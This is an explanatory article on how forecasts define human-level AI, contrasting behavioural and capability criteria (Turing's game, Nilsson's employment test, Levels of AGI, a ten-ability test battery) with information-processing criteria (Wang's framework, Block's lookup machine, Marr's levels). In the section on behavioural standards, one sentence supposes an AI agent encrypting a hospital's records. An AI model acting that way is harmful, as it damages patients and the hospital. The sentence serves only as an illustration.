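# Defining human-level AI in forecasts: matching human behaviour or matching human information processing

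## What a forecast of human-level AI has to specify

Human-level artificial intelligence is a machine whose intelligence is comparable to a human's. Pollsters have been asking AI researchers when it will arrive since the early 1970s. Any answer depends on what "comparable" means, and there are two competing families of criteria. A machine meets a behavioural criterion if it acts as a person would, or if it solves the problems and does the jobs that people do. It meets an information-processing criterion if it turns experience into action by roughly the same principles as a human, even if it behaves quite differently. A forecaster can name a year without saying which kind of criterion it refers to, and a set of interviews from the early 2010s contains an unusually clear example of this.

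### One question, two events

From 2011 to 2013 Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on the blog LessWrong, emailed academics and other researchers questions about AI and its risks and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the email, in which Kruel calls the exercise an informal interview. In the most relevant version of his first question, he asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming". He asked them to assume favourable politics and economics and no global catastrophe.

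Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who works on general-purpose AI systems, answered 2020, 2030 and 2050. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist and author of a book on machine ethics, answered 2020, 2030 and 2040. Hall did not explain how he understood "roughly as good as humans", but Wang said he meant that the AI would process information by roughly the same principles as people do. He did not mean that it would have the same behaviour or even the same capability, since its body, experience and motivation would differ from ours.

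Wang and Hall's replies to Kruel's next question, about how hard it would then be to build something substantially better, reflect this difference. Wang replied that "after that" AI could gain more powerful hardware and more knowledge, and so become more capable than people at solving problems. He thus placed the shared principles before the superior capability. Hall advised making 20,000 copies of the AI and organising them like Google or Apple, which is sensible only if one copy can already do the work of an employee.

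Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory has a system that proves theorems and designs bridges as well as any professional, but learns in a way no human does. On the plain reading of the question, the system would count as human-level AI for Hall but not for Wang. Now suppose the laboratory instead has a machine that learns and reasons on human principles, but has so far only spent a few months watching a warehouse through a ceiling camera. It may well be very bad at designing bridges, so Hall could not count it as human-level, although Wang could.

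### Reading the years, and checking them

Each set of three years is a rough sketch of a probability distribution. Wang's 2030 is his median, the year by which he thought the event as likely as not to have happened, which need not be the year he thought most likely. He put 10% of his probability before 2020, 40% between 2020 and 2030, 40% between 2030 and 2050, and 10% on a later date or never. Hall was more confident about the later dates and put the 40% after his median within a single decade. All of these figures are conditional on Kruel's proviso about politics and catastrophes. Kevin Korb, a researcher on Bayesian methods who answered 2050, 2200 and 2500, remarked that the proviso was unrealistic because there will be disruptions.

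Checking whether such a forecast came true requires an operationalisation, a stated, checkable condition that stands in for the vague event. Resolution is the decision, by a stated rule or a named judge, on whether the event has happened. "A computer beats the reigning world champion in a six-game chess match" is nearly its own operationalisation, and a newspaper report would be enough to resolve it. Kruel's question included neither an operationalisation nor a judge to resolve it.

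Several respondents' answers raised details that Kruel's questions had left open. Asked how quickly a human-level AI could make itself superhuman, William Uther, another AI researcher, wanted to know whether "human level" meant a robot that would end up as clever as a 20-year-old after twenty years of human-style training, and if so, whether Kruel meant the robot before or after training. A date for human-level AI depends on the same choice. Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist, thought that training could take about ten years even with the right program. Michael Dyer, who works on language understanding, declined to give percentages, partly because a first breakthrough and a cheap, commonplace product can be decades apart, as they were with the mobile phone. Any of these choices can move a date by ten years or more, and their effect also depends on the criterion for human-level AI. An untrained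 system might already qualify on Wang's reading, much as a newborn child already has a human mind, but it plainly would not if the criterion requires competent engineering.

### Why Kruel dropped "human-level"

Kruel had reworded the question that Wang and Hall answered. He first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", and much of his early mail was complaints about that phrase. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, objected that intelligence is too many-sided to have a level the way the sea does. He added that if the phrase meant an accurate simulacrum of a human being, his answer was "never", mostly because nobody needs one. In *QA with experts on risks from AI 2*, Kruel's second batch of interviews, Peter Bentley of University College London called human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase". He argued that in one sense all life on Earth has it, since all life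 has evolved for the same length of time and is equally able to survive in its niche.

Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, more helpfully replaced the question. He asked when AI would be able to do around 80% of the jobs that humans do, at least as well as humans, and answered 2030, 2050 and 2100. His version at least begins to operationalise human-level AI, but readers of the interview soon found problems with it. They asked whether "hold this door open" counts as a job, and whether a trade with one practitioner should count as much as a trade with a million. They also pointed out that if jobs are weighted by the number of people employed, the weights change as machines take over the work.

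In a comment under the same interviews, one reader told Kruel that the concept of human-level intelligence was "systematically causing trouble". The commenter thought that experts hear the phrase, think of the humanlike robots of science fiction, and then criticise those. The commenter proposed naming activities instead, such as programming, engineering and research. On the discussion page of *Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel says only that he twice asked LessWrong to refine the questions and changed them both times, without accepting every suggestion. The complaints are therefore the best evidence of his motive, and they are good evidence because the new question closely follows the form the commenter proposed.

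Kruel changed the question once more after Wang and Hall had replied. A reader pointed out that "roughly as good as humans" still suggested a machine whose abilities match ours one by one, so Kruel added "(or better, perhaps unevenly)". The question now set a minimum, and a machine far better than humans at mathematics but only equal to them at engineering would qualify. Wang would have found it harder to read this version as a question about the principles that define intelligence, as he had read the earlier one, because he saw no evidence that an AI could be substantially better than humans in those principles. The addition fits capabilities much more easily. The version Wang received had already dropped the word "human-level", but "as good as" was ambiguous in the same way.

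### What the pooled median is a median of

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by a research group that collects evidence about AI timelines, counts 37 interviewees. Twenty of them gave full quantitative answers, with medians of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. AI Impacts does not name the twenty, and the only condition it states for inclusion is giving all three years. Wang did so and is very probably among them. Nilsson also meets the condition, using his criterion of 80% of jobs, as does Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories, who gave 2032, 2052 and 2072 in reply to the old "human-level" wording.

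The pooled estimate of 2035 is the median of twenty experts' personal median years. An answer below the middle pair affects the result only by being below it, so Wang's 2030 would have had the same effect had he written 2015. What each expert was forecasting also has no effect on the calculation. Wang's 2030 was for a machine with human principles, while a neighbouring answer was for a machine with an engineer's competence. Because the experts dated several events under one name, the pooled 2035 does not show that they collectively thought any one event as likely as not by then.

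Mixing up AI that works on human principles with AI that has human competence matters more the further apart a respondent expects them to be. If the respondent expects them within a year or two of each other, it does little harm. To measure the gap, the same person has to date both, and Wang dated only one. Monica Anderson, an AI entrepreneur, volunteered dates for two events, though neither was the one Wang dated. Her median was 2026 for AI that could do science and the other listed subjects, and 2018, eight years earlier, for a program that truly understands a human language at the level of a 14-year-old.

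A much larger gap appears when AI Impacts divides the respondents by field. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public forecasts that also includes the Kruel interviews, the median is 2031 for Kruel's respondents in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the branch that aims at general-purpose systems, and 2062 for his other AI researchers. AI Impacts describes AGI researchers as more optimistic, which may fully explain the gap, but they may also have had a different event in mind. The forecast years alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

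AI Impacts carefully standardised the timing of loosely worded predictions in the same dataset. It recorded someone who said that AI "will arrive in about 2045" as thinking it more likely than not from 2045, and someone who said that it would not be here by 2080 as thinking it less likely than not at that date. It did not standardise what each speaker meant by AI, beyond removing entries that did not seem to be about general AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a study guide to Nick Bostrom's book, lists Kruel's three medians in a table with those of other surveys, under the headings "10% year", "50% year" and "90% year", as if all of them had forecast the same event.

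### Five ways for a computer to resemble a human

Wang develops the idea behind the gloss he gave Kruel in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces a notation for comparing the competing meanings of AI. He describes any agent, human or machine, over a period of time by its sequences of percepts P (everything it takes in), internal states S, and actions A. A human H is then the triple ⟨P_H, S_H, A_H⟩ and a computer C is ⟨P_C, S_C, A_C⟩. To define AI is to say in what sense C ≈ H, where "≈" means "is similar to". Lowercase letters stand for single items, so p_C(i) is what the computer perceives at moment i, and a_C(i) is what it does in response.

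| Wang's view | What has to be similar | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H | A watchmaker copies a watch cog by cog, and the copy runs like the original. |
| Behaviour | P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H | An understudy takes the same cues, and the audience cannot tell who is on stage. |
| Capability | For some moments i and j: p_C(i) ≈ p_H(j), a_C(i) ≈ a_H(j) | A dishwasher turns a dirty plate into a clean one, as a person at the sink does. |
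| Function | a_C(i) = f_C(p_C(i)), a_H(j) = f_H(p_H(j)), f_C ≈ f_H | A cash register and a shopkeeper both add up prices, though on different bills. |
| Principle | A_C = F_C(P_C), A_H = F_H(P_H), F_C ≈ F_H | Twins grow up in Lisbon and Seoul, learn to speak in the same way, and speak different languages. |

Two of the five are behavioural criteria. Wang's "behaviour" is the imitation criterion, which requires that nobody can tell the system's conduct from a person's. His example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. His "capability" is the capability criterion, which is much looser. The machine's history need not resemble a person's, as long as it produces the kind of solution a person would when it meets the kind of problem a person meets. Forecasters usually write "at least as well as humans", but the "≈" in the formula means only "similar", so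 a proof far better than any mathematician's would, read strictly, fail to match. Kruel's "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" allows for such results.

"Principle" is the information-processing criterion. Its function, F, maps an agent's entire history of percepts (P) to its entire history of actions (A), whereas a lowercase f maps one problem to one answer. If two agents have the same F but different sensors and different pasts, their P will differ, so their A will in general differ too. This is Wang's answer to Kruel, and it accounts for differences in body and experience. Wang also mentioned differences in motivation, but motivation has no symbol of its own, so one has to assume that it either comes from the agent's experience or belongs to F. If it belongs to F, the two agents' F's are less alike than they seemed.

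In Wang's notation, a machine could in theory meet the criterion about information processing with internals nothing like a brain's. The formula for this criterion, which Wang calls principle, compares how the human and the machine would respond to a whole course of experience, including courses that neither has had. The internal states S appear only in the formula for structure, a separate and much stricter criterion that requires the states themselves to correspond, as they would in an emulation of a brain. A machine that met the structure criterion would also satisfy the formula for behaviour, which is contained in the formula for structure.

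"Function" lies between the two families. It concerns one kind of problem at a time, as capability does, but it compares the rule that leads from problem to answer, as principle does, so the particular problems and answers may differ. Wang associates it with AI textbooks, which give separate chapters to functions such as searching, reasoning, learning and planning. He doubts that these functions together make up a mind. For instance, machine-learning research commonly treats "learning" as running one algorithm on data to produce another, which he considers a restricted version of human learning.

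Wang argues that the five are different objectives, not stages or parts of a single one, and that progress towards one need not be progress towards another. He chooses a form of principle, which he describes as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Kruel's other correspondents can be placed in the same scheme. Nilsson's date of 2050 is for capability. Hayes answered "never" to a simulacrum, which is behaviour in the imitation sense. Uther thought that a system with human-level general intelligence would "surely" behave the same way as a human, which Wang denied. Bentley used a standard close to structure when he wrote that an artificial brain could resemble ours only by going through a very similar evolutionary history.

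## The case for judging by what a system does

Wang's preference for shared principles is a minority view. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written for Google DeepMind, reviews nine prominent definitions of AGI and finds that most concern what a system can accomplish, regardless of mechanism. Its own first rule for a definition is to focus on capabilities, not processes.

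### Why behaviour is an attractive standard

Outsiders can check what a system does more easily than how it works. A county engineer could test the claim that a machine designs bridges as well as a professional by giving it a river, a load and a budget, then asking colleagues to inspect the drawings without telling them who made them. To check that the machine learns by the same principles as humans, she would need its training history, quite possibly its internals, and an account of human learning that psychologists agree on. Morris and colleagues find the question of whether a machine can think interesting, but they separate it from what the machine can do, which they consider easier to measure and more important for its effects on the world.

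The effects of AI depend on what systems do. An employer who considers replacing a bookkeeper cares whether the accounts balance. If an AI agent encrypts a hospital's records, the hospital suffers the same harm whether or not the agent reasoned like a human criminal. People who ask for the date of human-level AI usually want to know when to expect such effects, so it makes sense to forecast when the behaviour that causes them will appear.

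This argument supports judging systems by their behaviour more strongly than it supports using human level as the threshold. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, points out that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it outperforms people in a few strategic domains. Someone who cares only about consequences might do better to forecast those domains separately. Consequences also depend on whether and how people use a system. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" for the pictures it could produce, but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best work. They still define AGI by what a system could do, so a legal ban on using a system would not count against it. An economist forecasting unemployment would want to count such a ban, because it would limit the system's effect on jobs.

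A behavioural criterion also needs no theory of how minds work. The term AGI goes back to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He required systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, as well as to do the work people do. Morris and colleagues argue that this likeness to the brain is unnecessary because language models have succeeded without human-like learning. That will persuade people who already judge by performance, but Wang could reply that language models have succeeded at a different objective. Morris and colleagues also reject consciousness as a requirement, because scientists have no agreed way to detect it. In a footnote they add that research into the inner workings of neural networks may one day make process-based measures possible, and that future definitions might use them, so their case against judging by process rests partly on what could be measured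 in 2023.

### Imitation: Turing's game

Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his imitation game, a person exchanges written messages with hidden partners and tries to work out which are human and which are machines. Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. He regarded success as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary, because a machine could lose the game by doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. On his view, then, thinking machines will have arrived by the year a machine passes, and possibly earlier.

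Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, because most people cannot do so either. Instantly answering 289,421 would show that a machine was not human. To pass as human, it would have to hide its skill at arithmetic, and nobody buying a machine to do accounts would want that.

Weak machines can also pass the imitation game. Morris and colleagues note that in practice it often shows how easy it is to fool people, and they consider it insufficient as a test for AGI because modern language models pass some versions of it. In the extreme case, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, a machine finds all its replies in an enormous lookup table. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, found it paradoxical that critics say the test is too behavioural, too tied to language and too detached from the physical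 world, and then call for even broader and harder tests. The complaints about language and the physical world are not objections to judging by behaviour, since a tester can ask for more kinds of behaviour.

### Capability: Nilsson's jobs

The capability criterion does not require a machine to pass as human. In 2005 Nilsson proposed the "employment test", in which machines have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. In his lecture slides he presented it alongside the Turing test as a way of knowing whether a computer is intelligent, and listed occupations including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

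Progress on this test is the fraction of listed jobs that machines can do acceptably. A machine that could replace the receptionist, the examiner and the programmer, but none of the other three, would score 50%. A forecaster can track this fraction over the years and extrapolate it, which is hard to do with a yes-or-no definition. Nilsson's answer to Kruel was a forecast on the same scale, with a threshold of around 80% of jobs. The online essay *Beyond the Turing Test* likewise replaces the question of whether AI can think with whether it can "hold down a job".

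The readers of Kruel's interviews had already asked how to count and weight jobs, but Nilsson's test has other gaps. A thousand special-purpose machines could raise the fraction as far as one general-purpose machine, so a forecaster who means a single system has to say so. Morris and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. The same criticism applies to Nilsson's test. Finally, the test includes physical jobs such as roofer's helper, for which a machine needs a body, whereas most definitions of AGI cover only non-physical tasks. Removing the cleaner and the roofer's helper from the six occupations above raises the same machine's score from 50% to 75%.

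### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold for human-level AI with levels, modelled on the standard levels of driving automation. They rate systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
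|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
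| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

Morris and colleagues later renamed Level 4 "Exceptional". A general system is rated at a level if it meets that level's minimum on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. In September 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them Emerging AGI overall. They require a general system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask a human for help. Physical skills add to generality but are optional.

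The levels are harder to reach than their names suggest because a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, a system has to translate as well as the median translator and give tax advice as good as the median tax adviser's. Hardly anyone is that good at more than a few skilled tasks, so a "Competent" AGI would have a broader range of skills than any living person.

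Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark, so anyone who uses their levels in a forecast must first decide which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since individual humans are inconsistent too, yet the levels themselves specify only "most" tasks. "Competent AGI by 2030" could therefore mean 55% of the tasks or 95%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer a finer scale for breadth in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, they object that Morris and colleagues recognise only "narrow" and "general", and they propose five levels of generality instead.

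### A test battery built on a theory of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do supply a list of abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, based on more than a century of statistical work by psychologists on how mental test scores correlate across people. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities, give each a maximum of 10 points, and divide those points among narrower skills. A system with all 100 points is an AGI. Long-term memory storage, for instance, has 4 points for associating things, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

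| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

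These appear to be the latest scores. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57% is no guide to the systems of late 2026. The scores also involve some judgement. The battery describes tasks and gives examples, and anyone may grade a system using the best tests available, so two graders can reach different totals. A total of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is much more than having a degree.

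The definition is a mixed case because its categories come from a theory of human cognition, but systems are scored on performance. The theory mainly describes which abilities people have, not the steps by which they reason or remember, so a machine could score 100 and still fail Wang's test of shared principles.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to a process criterion when they discuss "capability contortions". For example, a chatbot with no lasting memory can seem to remember a user's project if its developers put the project's whole history into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. On a pure capability criterion, this is fine as long as it works. Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as masking a missing ability, but their main evidence is again about performance. The method takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated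 context.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, gives a reason for caution about any such battery. Psychologists developed human tests to distinguish between people or to judge a person's fitness for something, and the results can mislead when the test-taker is a machine. A person who can recite the rules of chemistry in an exam can nearly always read the label on a bottle too, so examiners don't check, but with a machine they have to check both. The breadth of the battery partly addresses this problem, since it includes many things that are easy for people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google's follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, also uses a framework of cognitive abilities, but criticises existing efforts for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

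### The claim that human-level AI has already arrived

Four months after Hendrycks and colleagues published a score of 57%, four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics argued in *Nature* that AI's behaviour already shows human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They point out that human judges took GPT-4.5 for a person in 73% of its Turing-test conversations, that AI has performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that experiments have confirmed hypotheses generated by AI.

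They weigh increasingly demanding tiers of evidence and see no need for a single decisive test, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. They say people judge each other's intelligence the same way. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few humans achieve it. They think frontier language models have reached the first two.

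Both groups judge by what systems do, and most of their disagreement is about how to treat gaps. GPT-5 lost all 10 points for memory storage, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues liken to amnesia. Yet most people would call a woman with severe amnesia intelligent if she could converse, prove theorems and plan a holiday. If a person can have general intelligence despite such a gap, GPT-5's 57% score does not refute Chen and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues require the full range of a well-educated adult's abilities, which the woman would also lack. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to adjudicate claims about AGI, likewise concludes that the systems in the 2025 study fail if the standard is parity in every ability, because their profiles are uneven.

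*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written in reply, criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but objects more to the question itself than to their argument. The slip matters for forecasts because many people who give dates for AGI have in mind a machine that can replace most workers, and evidence of general intelligence in the everyday sense does not show that such a machine exists. Another response is that Chen and colleagues treat humans and language models as two black boxes and compare only their outputs, although engineers designed one of the boxes and know its operating principles. Anyone who argues this is in effect rejecting the behavioural criterion, because they accept the olympiad medals but dispute what the medals are evidence of.

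### Uneven abilities and the choice of weights

Any capability test with more than one task needs a rule for combining the results, and the choice of rule can determine whether a system with uneven abilities counts as human-level. Suppose a typical educated adult scores 100 on each of three abilities, and a machine scores 180 in mathematics, 120 in writing and 30 in remembering what it learned last week.

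| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (180 + 120 + 30) / 3 = 110 | Above human level |
| Half the weight on memory, a quarter on each of the others | 45 + 30 + 15 = 90 | Below human level |
| Equal weights, no credit above 100 | (100 + 100 + 30) / 3 ≈ 77 | Below human level |
| At least 100 on most abilities | 2 of 3 | Human level |
| At least 100 on every ability | 2 of 3 | Not human level |

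If mathematics and writing share the remaining weight equally, the machine qualifies as long as memory gets no more than 5/12 of the total, or about 42%. GPT-5's real overall score is just as sensitive to the choice of weights. It has 36 of the 40 points (90%) for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 points (35%) for everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one choice among many.

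Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the point in general form. He measures the generality of an agent A, with a resource budget B, as

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)],

the agent's expected performance Π on a task τ drawn from a distribution μ. The weights in the example above play the part of μ. Majumdar argues that a claim to have built AGI is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, the distribution, the performance measure and the budget. He adds that "human" is no fixed reference point either, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. Yampolskiy shows how far the choice of distribution can go. Averaged over all possible problems, he suggests, the AI abilities of 2020, if combined in one agent, would already have beaten any individual person. Very few of those problems matter to anyone, so this average is of little use for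 deciding when to expect a machine that can run an office.

Defenders of the capability criterion can reasonably reply that weights matter only while a system scores above 100 on some abilities and below 100 on others. Once the machine scores at least 100 on all three, every weighting puts it at 100 or above. The date of human-level AI is therefore vague but not arbitrary. The vague period runs from when a machine first qualifies under some reasonable weighting to when it qualifies under all of them, and it could be long. A forecaster can shorten it by choosing weights that suit the forecast's purpose, for example by weighting jobs by their share of the national wage bill in a given year.

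A high threshold also prevents a system from qualifying when it lacks one ability entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no memory storage at all. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, forecasts when a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95%. He gives a 50% chance that this happens by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that scores above 95% loses fewer than 5 points in total, so it must have more than 5 of the 10 points for every ability, including memory storage.

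There is some evidence, though limited, that abilities go together closely enough to make this problem small in practice. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variance in scores on five benchmarks across 19 language models released between 2023 and early 2025. But all five benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, science or programming in text, where GPT-5 was strong anyway. A shared factor also shows only that models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others. If every model had an equally poor memory, memory would add nothing to the variance, but every model's memory would still be worse than a human's.

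### When a machine's success changes the label

People have often stopped regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI shift as specialised systems master tasks that once seemed to need a human intellect. If this always happens, no system can ever meet a capability criterion, because people drop each task from the criterion once a machine masters it.

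Yampolskiy quotes an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec that helps to explain the pattern. Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape slowly flooded by advancing computers, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People had thought of chess as a peak because it is hard for humans, and they expected a machine that could play it to be capable of much else, as a human champion is. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion but could do nothing else, so Morris and colleagues list it as a Virtuoso in the narrow column. Given that evidence, it was reasonable to drop chess as a test of general intelligence.

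Chen and colleagues compare a sceptic who always predicts failure just beyond the latest achievement to someone who clings to a theory by retreating whenever it fails. The comparison is fair for a critic who will not name any performance that would change their mind, but not for one who named a broad set of tasks years ago and is still waiting for AI to do some of them. Having critics list the tasks in advance would distinguish the two, and a forecaster who uses the capability criterion has to write such a list anyway. The list need not contain the word "intelligent", so later disagreement about the word cannot change the result.

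Some proposals, however, leave the list of tasks open. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, partly because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. The additions make the benchmark harder to pass by training for known questions, but a system that would have qualified under the 2027 edition might fail the 2030 one. Nilsson's fraction can also change over time if its weights follow employment, as Kruel's readers noticed. A forecast made in 2026 should therefore name the 2026 list and weights.

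## The case for judging by how a system processes information

A machine can pass a published exam of 500 questions by looking up 500 stored answers, but nobody would think it had learned the subject. New questions would expose it. Ned Block's lookup table is harder to expose because it holds an answer to everything an examiner could ask.

### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it. He starts by improving the view he opposes, which judges intelligence by behaviour alone. Turing's game relies on a human judge, and judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program, roughly, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in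 private. Block therefore drops the judge. On the improved view, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody makes.

Block then describes a machine with that capacity. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps writing those replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the examiner's next remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Block credits the machine with "the intelligence of a toaster", because anything clever it types, such as a pun, was thought of by the programmers.

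He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The man plays brilliantly on both boards without needing to understand any of the moves.

Block's argument shows that one way of producing sensible behaviour does not count as intelligence. It does not show that an intelligent system has to work as humans do, and Block says that it need not. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology is very different from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. Anyone who wants human-level AI to work on the same principles as the human mind, as Wang does, therefore needs a further argument.

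Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent but rejects Block's explanation. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, and compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else is whispering to him. His argument depends largely on whether the origin of the words counts as part of the suitor's behaviour, and a judge who sees only the transcript cannot tell where they came from.

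### The size of the table

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block arbitrarily assumes that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms.

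Block answers that the machine has to be logically possible, not feasible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He also thinks a smaller version might be feasible. The examiner could keep to Basic English, which has 850 words, and the programmers could store shared openings once, in a branching tree. Real people also misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a fairly small tree and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. Block concedes that these measures would only delay the explosion in the tree's size.

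Block's main answer is good against a definition of intelligence but weaker against a forecaster's criterion. A forecaster only has to classify machines that somebody might build, and none of them will store 10^1500 conversations. A forecaster can consistently accept his argument and still judge by behaviour, on the grounds that in our universe only an intelligent machine could pass a long and varied enough test. Versions of the machine that need less storage are more worrying in practice, because real tests are short and their questions often resemble published ones.

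### How much of the processing has to match

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence, where two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, where they also follow the same procedure. Suppose two shop assistants work out the price of 48 pencils at 25p each. One does long multiplication. The other halves 48 and doubles 25 to get 24 × 50, then does the same again to get 12 × 100, which is 1,200p. The assistants are weakly equivalent because they will agree on every such calculation, but they are not strongly equivalent because they use different methods. An observer could probably tell them apart by timing them and noting where they make mistakes.

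Some definitions of AI require only weak equivalence. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, takes the field's main question to be how much of cognition is computable. A process is computable if some algorithm has the same inputs and outputs, whether or not living things use that algorithm. But Rapaport points out that Turing used a stricter standard when he conceived his abstract computing machines, analysing how people solve a problem and devising an algorithm that solves it in the same way.

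In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which an information-processing system can be analysed. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses these levels to explain why people disagree about what makes a machine human-like.

| Marr's level | What it describes | The shop assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem the system solves, and why | Finding the total price, so that the customer pays the right amount |
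| Algorithmic | The representations and procedures it uses | Long multiplication, or doubling and halving |
| Implementational | The physical system that carries them out | Brain cells and a pencil, or the chip in a till |

A machine can resemble people at one level and not at the others. Strong equivalence requires a match at the algorithmic level. The structure criterion requires a match at a lower level, with internal states that correspond to those of a brain. Ying and colleagues place most current comparisons of AI with humans nearest to the computational level, because those comparisons cover only inputs and outputs.

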